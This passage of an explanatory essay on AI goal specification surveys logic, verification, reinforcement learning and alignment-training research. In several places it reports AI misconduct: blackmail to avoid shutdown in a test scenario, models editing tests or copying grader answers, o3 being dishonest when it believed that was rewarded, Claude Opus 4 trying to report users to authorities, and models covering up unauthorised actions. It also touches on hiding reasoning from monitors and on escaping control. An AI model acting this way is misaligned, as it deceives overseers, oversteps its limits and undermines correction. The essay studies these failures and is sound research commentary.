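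The table also fits failures outside robotics. Erdős Problem 728 lacked a bound, so its axioms were incomplete. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers is a case of reinterpretation. The agent that followed the anti-expert had learned the wrong goal. Solovay's theory belongs in two rows, because it has a false axiom and all its models contain nonstandard numbers.

### Where the likeness is literal

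Some tools for checking software do run into nonstandard models. Murali, Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Complete first-order reasoning for functional programs*, study a method that tools such as Liquid Haskell and Leon use. These tools replace functions with their definitions, step by step, and pass the result to an automatic solver. One example concerns a property R of lists of numbers:

- The empty list doesn't have R.
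- A list with one item has R if the item is 1.
- A longer list has R if its first two items are equal and the list without its first item also has R.

If an ordinary list has R, all its items are 1. The method can't even prove that the first item is 1, because the axioms for lists also have models containing endless lists. An endless list of 2s can have R, since its first two items are always equal and it has no last item that would have to be 1.

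Murali and colleagues call such structures "rogue nonstandard models". They prove that for a broad class of definitions, the method proves exactly the theorems that are true in all models of the combined axioms. So whenever it fails to prove something true of ordinary lists, that statement is false in some rogue model. Requiring every list to have a whole number as its length doesn't solve the problem, because the length may be a nonstandard number. The user has to supply a further fact, proved by induction, that excludes the rogue model. These failures take up the user's time, but they don't make the tool accept a false theorem.

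Cousot (2026), in *Nonstandard Axiomatic Semantics*, finds a similar gap in Hoare logic, a standard system for proving what is true when a program stops, given what was true when it started. An ordinary run of the program "while x is below 0, add 1 to x" might start at −3 and count up to 0. Cousot also considers a run …, −2, −1, 0 that has no start but stops at 0, and proves that allowing such runs doesn't change which statements are valid in Hoare logic. Hoare logic alone therefore doesn't determine what counts as a run of the program.

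The proposed repair counts the steps of each run with ordinals, a number system in which no sequence can decrease forever. Ordinary runs meet its requirements, so existing proofs remain valid. Like second-order induction, the repair depends on our reading its own terms as intended.

An AI system's goal can have the same gap if it has no time limit. A theory may prove that the room will be clean some day, even though it will not be clean on any ordinary day. The agents in the button theorem rely on a theorem of this kind, and so does a robot that uses a cleaning fluid only because PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that a safety proof exists.

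In both cases, the theory proves a false claim that something exists, and the claim doesn't limit how far away or how large that thing is. Adding a limit removes the difficulty. The designer can set a deadline for cleaning the room, and the robot can require the safety proof itself.

### Do obstacles in logic matter for practical AI?

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess recent papers by MIRI. One reviewer took MIRI to believe that robust reasoning would be "meaningfully analogous" to logical reasoning, so that whatever obstructs proofs would also obstruct practical systems. Soares (2016) replied for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* that this wasn't quite its view. Soares wrote that the systems MIRI had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do, that practical advanced AI would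 almost certainly not be based on logic, and that MIRI used logic because logic already had precise tools for describing claims about long computations, including the reasoner's own.

Another reviewer expected real agents to rely on heuristics and use logic only when it was useful. Soares answered that a heuristic approximating an unworkable method probably won't work well either, and that paradoxes of self-reference also arise outside logic. The button example supports the second point, since agents that use probabilities face the same problem.

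Machine learning research gives some independent support. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, consider goals written in linear temporal logic, a language with terms such as "always" and "eventually". The agents learn from experience and don't have to prove anything. The paper examines when such an agent can be guaranteed, with high probability, a nearly optimal policy after finitely many interactions with an unfamiliar environment. It proves that this is possible only for goals that can be decided within a fixed number of steps.

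Suppose a robot has to put a vase on one of two shelves, and the goal is that the vase never falls. One shelf is perfectly safe, while the other has a small fixed chance of collapsing each day, so a vase left there will almost certainly fall eventually. However long the robot plans to watch the shelves, the daily risk could be so small that neither would probably collapse in that time, so the robot couldn't reliably tell them apart. This resembles the logical problem in that finite evidence can't settle a claim about unlimited time, though every day in the example is an ordinary one.

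One reply is that real agents have finite horizons. A deadline does make the goal learnable in principle, but if it is distant, learning can still take a very long time. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), agents can learn with such guarantees if the goal is total reward up to a deadline, or if later rewards count for less. If the vase has to last only 30 years, or about 11,000 days, the robot can more or less ignore a daily risk of one in a billion, but not one of one in 11,000. At that higher risk, it would have to watch a shelf for roughly 11,000 days to expect even one collapse.

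One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers suggested getting around the Löbian obstacle in a similar way, by letting agents build successors up to any chosen finite depth. Soares agreed that this helps in a sense, but thought it missed the underlying problem. MIRI was using the paradoxes to find out what was missing from existing theories of reasoning, and wasn't planning to run such agents.

That is a reasonable way to do theoretical research, but it doesn't show that practical systems will meet the same obstacle. An approximation can also avoid a flaw that the ideal method has. For example, the agents with 1-consistent theories and a time limit on their proof searches do eventually press the button. Another reviewer thought the obstacle probably wouldn't affect probabilistic reasoners that judged their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. Soares agreed with most of that review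 and observed that people more or less trust themselves most of the time.

Neither side expected people to have a strong, principled understanding of how early smarter-than-human AI systems reason. Soares guessed that much of the remaining disagreement was over how hard it would be to make such systems safe without that understanding, and no theorem about arithmetic can settle that question.

The finite-horizon reply also does not address ordinary specification gaming. Covering the camera works within the hour, and AI models that edited tests or copied answers from a scoring program's memory needed only a finite number of ordinary steps.

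## Can an AI be given the intended goal without a complete statement of it?

Someone who asks a colleague to clean the office doesn't have to add that covering the camera won't count, because the colleague knows what the request is for and infers the rest. A cleaning robot that could do the same wouldn't need a complete list of conditions. This matters because several authors have recently argued that no list, however long, could be complete.

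### What testing can't rule out

In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan summarises an argument about large language models that he published in 2024. It applies the reasoning of Kripke's puzzle about addition to an AI model's goal:

1. Whatever developers have observed of an AI model by a given date is finite.
2. Countless interpretations of the model's goal fit that record but lead to different behaviour later, and some of them are harmful.
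3. So the record can't show which interpretation the model has learned.

Arvan concludes that nobody can know whether a language model has learned a "misaligned" interpretation of its goal until after it misbehaves. On this view, safety testing can give only an illusion of safety.

The premises are right, but they are also true of a pocket calculator. No finite set of sums proves that it will add correctly tomorrow, yet people have good reason to rely on it. They need evidence that it will rarely fail, but they don't need to know exactly which rule it follows. Suppose an AI model passes 3,000 tests drawn at random from the situations in which people will use it. If it failed in more than 0.1% of those situations, the chance of a perfect record would be below 5%. The test results are therefore good evidence that the model rarely fails, though they don't identify its goal.

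A failure rate of 0.1% may still be too high, since it would allow 1,000 failures a day in a system that makes a million decisions a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble later use. That assumption is riskier for AI models than for calculators, because "behave well when somebody is testing" is a simple rule that an AI model could learn. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, a version of o3 from late in training was honest or dishonest depending on what it believed its grader rewarded. Evidence like this gives a specific reason for concern, which the mere existence of other interpretations does not.

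### Can a specification capture all harm?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues from information theory that no specification can completely capture what counts as harm. Let O be the correct classification of actions as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about whether an action is harmful before we consult the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that if harm is external to the specification, then

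I(O; I) < H(O)

Since O is external, it contains information that is not in I. But a perfect specification would determine O completely, so no specification is perfect.

Whether the theorem is true depends on what "external" means. If it means that the specification leaves some cases undecided, the theorem is true but only restates its assumption. The theorem is false if "external" means that something outside the specification decides what counts as harm. For example, a town council decides the speed limit, so the limit is external to a car's software in this second sense, but software with the rule "no faster than 50 km/h" can still match the council's limit in every case.

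Young has a better point about disagreement. Suppose a medical AI has to minimise harm, and can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Treating the five may minimise total harm, while treating the one minimises the worst harm to any individual. If people haven't settled which of these "minimise harm" means, there is no complete classification for a specification to match. But a doctor faces the same choice, and we don't call doctors unsafe merely because reasonable people would choose differently.

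Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with a lower ratio indicating a more dangerous system. A small example shows that this can go wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 equally likely actions are harmful, and compare two specifications:

| Specification | Harmful actions it forbids | Harmless actions it forbids | Harmful actions it allows | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.57 |
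| Narrow | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.83 |

The narrow specification has the higher ratio but allows ten harmful actions. The cautious one prevents all the harm, but it captures less information about harm because it forbids harmless actions along with the harmful ones. So an incomplete specification can be safe, though the added caution makes the system less useful. Young recommends designing systems that act cautiously where they are uncertain, and doesn't conclude that safe AI is impossible.

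Young also conjectures, citing Löb's theorem, that an agent whose goal contains ambiguous concepts can't fully trust its own criteria. But Löb's theorem concerns what a theory can prove about its own proofs, and it would still hold if everyone agreed on what harm is.

### Fixed values in a changing world

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, combines three claims from philosophy:

- **Facts don't settle values.** A person who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the record of the choice looks the same. Even a complete record of what people choose doesn't imply what they ought to choose.
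- **Values have no common measure.** The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that no single scale ranks liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values. If so, no utility function fully represents them.
- **Fixed values misfit new situations.** An AI system changes the world it works in, and with it what people's words mean in practice. Suppose an assistant learns to get a user's explicit approval before it acts. If it also learns to cultivate the user's trust, the user may approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still obtains "consent" in the original sense, but no longer protects the user's independence.

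Researchers have partial remedies for each difficulty, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine one another. For instance, developers can keep several objectives separate instead of adding them into one score, but the system still has to act when the objectives conflict, and data about what people do can't determine which should take priority. The objectives also change meaning as the system operates. Spizzirri calls this combination a trap, which takes effect when a specification stops changing in response to what it governs.

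Spizzirri doesn't claim to have proved that every fixed specification must fail, and accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people supervise. But Spizzirri's claims about facts and values support less than they seem to. Designers can choose some values themselves instead of deriving them all from data. They can decide that the assistant must obtain consent, and they can use data to learn what people count as consent. Spizzirri replies that such a decision is itself a moral assumption, which is true, but anyone who acts has to make some moral assumptions. Values without a common measure can also agree about many cases. For example, no reasonable balance of liberty, equality and mercy favours poisoning a city's water.

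The claim about new situations is more worrying, because it predicts a particular way that a well-chosen specification can go wrong. Developers could keep updating the specification, but in Spizzirri's view this only replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". Whether updates are frequent enough depends on how quickly the specification's meaning drifts and how much harm the system can do between them, and the argument doesn't settle either. Spizzirri would prefer a system whose values develop through continuing interaction with people, but leaves open whether anyone can build one. Such values could also develop in a direction nobody wanted, so people would still need a way to judge the changes.

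### How people share meanings

People have no complete definition of harm either, and each person's past behaviour fits many rules, yet they still follow most of each other's instructions. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, explain this with two ideas from Wittgenstein's later work. The first is that a sentence's meaning lies in how people use it, not in its symbols. The second, familiar from Kripke's puzzle, is that a rule never fully determines its own application. On this view, people continue the sequence 1, 2, 3, … in the same way because they had similar training.

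Wittgenstein's example of a contradictory order, "leave the room and don't leave the room", illustrates the same point. The order baffles people because nobody has taught them how to respond to it. A community could train its members to respond by staying in the room and letting their minds wander. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya conclude that people start out misaligned with one another, and that shared training, group membership and seeing others apply the rules keep them aligned.

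They apply this to an imaginary AI system that is told to reduce the number of people with cancer and does so by poisoning the water supply. A more precise instruction would help, but gaps may always remain, so they recommend also training the system in how people use such instructions.

This answers the objection that an instruction is useless unless it rules out every alternative reading, but it doesn't guarantee that training will work as well on AI systems as it does on people. People have similar bodies and needs, depend on one another's goodwill, and keep correcting each other throughout their lives. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya also define alignment by performance, not by inner values or goals. That makes it hard to describe what is wrong with a system that performs well only while people are watching. Yet their own imaginary AI system does this when its designers test it in a simulation.

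### Understanding an instruction and following it

Language models have already learned from an enormous number of examples of people using words. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this weakens a common reason for expecting catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that must cure cancer as quickly as possible, and so gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would consider this. It replied that it would not, because its purpose would be to save lives and not to create unnecessary harm.

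Thorstad accepts that AI systems can learn slightly wrong goals, and discusses an agent that was supposed to open chests but learned to collect keys. But any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. Thorstad, following the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, thinks language models' moral understanding makes them much less likely to exploit a badly stated goal. If so, a designer would no longer have to put every exception into a formula.

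A system can understand what somebody meant and still do something else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a fictional scenario in which an AI model with the goal of serving American interests learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down, and that he is having an affair. In a typical transcript that ends in blackmail, the model observes that using this information "could be considered blackmail", reasons that its goal matters more, and goes ahead. Nothing in the transcript suggests that it misunderstood what blackmail is.

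The study also suggests why a sensible answer in conversation, like GPT-4o's, is weak evidence about what an AI model will do as an agent. Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this training didn't cover the blackmail scenario, so the models fell back on what they had learned earlier from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

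Thorstad could fairly answer that blackmail in a fictional test is far from the disempowerment of humanity, the outcome that paper discusses. A model's understanding is also useful even if it isn't sufficient, because developers can train a model to act on concepts it already has, without defining them.

### Acting only where the readings agree

Another approach is to leave the goal ambiguous and make the system cautious about the ambiguity. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, say it seems impossible to state formally how right and wrong behaviour differ without listing every case, and compare the task to writing laws without loopholes. They instead propose a "Scientist AI", a system trained to explain observations and estimate probabilities, with no goals of its own to pursue in the world. Among other uses, it could act as a guardrail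 for AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if that probability is higher than people are willing to accept.

Suppose a cleaning robot has the instruction "clear the floor" and is about to throw away some loose papers. The guardrail assigns 95% probability to the reading that loose papers are rubbish, and 5% to the reading that they are somebody's work and the robot should stack them. If the limit on the probability of harm is 1%, the guardrail blocks the action, and if the limit is 10%, it doesn't. The strictest policy blocks an action whenever any plausible reading forbids it. The designer then doesn't have to know which reading is correct, as long as the correct one is among the plausible ones.

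This kind of caution makes the system less useful. Suppose each plausible reading forbids 10% of actions, chosen independently. With one reading the system can take 90% of actions, but with ten it can take only about 35%. The loss is smaller if the readings mostly forbid the same actions.

Sometimes the strict policy forbids every option. In Young's triage case, one reading of "minimise harm" forbids treating the single patient first, the other forbids treating the five first, and both forbid doing nothing. The system then needs a default, such as asking a doctor. Asking is reasonable for rare decisions, but Spizzirri points out that people can't decide every case for a system that works at scale.

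The guardrail also needs a good estimate of what people would count as harm, so it still has to learn human concepts. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the Scientist AI closer to the single best solution of its training task. But even the best probabilities won't protect against a reading the system has left out. If it considers only readings of "harm" that mean bodily harm, it will approve an action that ruins somebody's reputation.

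### Reading rules as courts do

Courts also apply texts that don't settle every case, and they have developed ways to narrow the possible readings. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares this with Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. In that method, an AI model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and a model also judges which of two answers fits a principle better. Further training then rewards the preferred kind of answer, so what the model learns depends on how the judging model interprets the principles.

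He and colleagues illustrate the risk with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction. They gave these laws to GPT-4 and asked it to act as a robot operating a lift. A passenger had mentioned a deadly epidemic and an order to stay indoors. When a couple got in and asked for the lobby, GPT-4 kept the doors shut to protect them. It later let them out, reasoning that longer confinement might do more harm than good.

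To measure how ambiguous real principles are, the researchers had five AI models judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules from Claude's constitution. The judges failed to agree in more than half of the cases for 20 of the rules, and in more than 85% for two. One of those two requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

These figures also show a possible drawback of the strict policy. Whenever the judges disagree about whether a response complies, at least one of them thinks it doesn't. A guardrail that blocked a response whenever any judge objected would therefore block more than half of the responses under each of those 20 rules, even though the responses come from everyday conversations.

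Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers adapted the rules. Under Anthropic's rules, a judge chooses which of two responses better supports, for example, freedom and equality. The adapted rules require a single response to support them. A judge can call two answers about a spreadsheet a tie, but it is unclear whether one such answer "supports freedom". The researchers also counted one dissenting judge in five as a lack of agreement.

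He and colleagues then gave all five judges the same method of interpretation. They tried 12 methods based on legal practice, including reading a rule narrowly by its words and reading it broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the judges disagreed the most, or close to it, when they had no method. Many methods reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

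The researchers also argue that restricting the permitted methods can never increase disagreement, but this isn't true in general. If a response complies under four methods but not under a fifth, keeping only the fifth and one of the others turns a four-to-one split into an even one. The measured improvement is better evidence than this argument.

Judges can agree on an interpretation and still be wrong. For example, five judges who all read Asimov's law broadly might agree that the couple should stay in the lift. Courts have some protection against such mistakes, because a higher court can overrule a decision, lawmakers can amend the text, and judges may set aside a reading that no reasonable person would accept.

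A vague rule may have had consequences outside such tests. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for conduct it judged "egregiously immoral". *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, by Nadeem, He and colleagues, suggests that a possible explanation is the rule that Claude should prefer responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run". The longer paper acknowledges that a causal link is hard to establish.

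Anthropic has since replaced that list of rules, so the figure of 20 rules out of 56 doesn't describe the current document. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the earlier constitution relied on explicit principles, while the new one puts more weight on judging each situation. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have, and admits that Claude may not always live up to them. He and colleagues had also noted that courts can consult records of what lawmakers intended, and that the old rules came with no such record. The new constitution partly makes up for this by explaining its authors' intentions, but it also gives the reader more text to interpret.

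### Do trained values carry over to new situations?

Whichever approach developers choose, they can train a system on only a small part of the situations it will meet. Kutasov and colleagues tested how far better behaviour spreads beyond the training examples. They used three fictional scenarios that offer an AI model an unethical way to reach its goal: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. Each training set below contains examples for Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate:

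| Training examples | Size (millions of tokens) | Unethical actions in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI declines to act unethically in similar scenarios | about 30 | 15% |
| The same, with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3% |
| More examples with fuller reasoning | about 85 | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

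In the sets with similar scenarios, the AI always declined to act unethically, and the results depended mainly on whether it also explained its reasons. The examples of advice were much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much of the similar-scenario data. In the last step of producing the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of unethical actions was 19%.

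The model trained on advice also did best on the overall measure of misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios close to the test had reduced unethical actions in the test, but behaviour elsewhere did not improve as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

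In another experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though few of the stories resembled the test. In separate runs, the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

In these results, the same refusals led to different behaviour depending on the reasons that came with them, so the refusals alone hadn't determined what the model learned. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Model Spec Midtraining*, where they trained AI models on documents about a written specification before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values because their documents described different specifications. So examples do leave a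 model's values open, as Arvan says, but developers can influence which values it learns.

Training has also reduced other failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the problems on a test that the agents hadn't optimised for, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had public tests, which made progress easy to measure.

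Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, gives a less favourable assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every Claude model released from Opus 4.5 onwards, so those methods have not made good behaviour reliable everywhere.

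The two assessments are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues show that broad improvement is possible, while Lindsey's concerns how often developers achieve it. Kutasov and colleagues also found that narrow training carries over badly, and their successes come from a few carefully built sets of examples and from tests on older, mostly smaller models. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards if its training encouraged that.

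Lindsey adds that misbehaviour may become harder to notice. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more of what led to an action. The interpretability team is therefore working on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly. If these methods work, developers could sometimes detect a wrong goal before the model acts on it, which Arvan considers impossible. This would be useful even if developers couldn't be certain.

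In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. One reason to worry more about future models is that a more capable system will encounter situations in which it could escape human control. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls these situations "dangerous inputs" and wants AI systems to have motivations that hold even there. The plan begins by making sure that a system follows instructions on safe inputs, where developers can check the results. A perfect record in 3,000 such tests would be little evidence of how the system would behave on dangerous inputs, because developers can't include a real chance to escape in the tests without risking that the system will take it.
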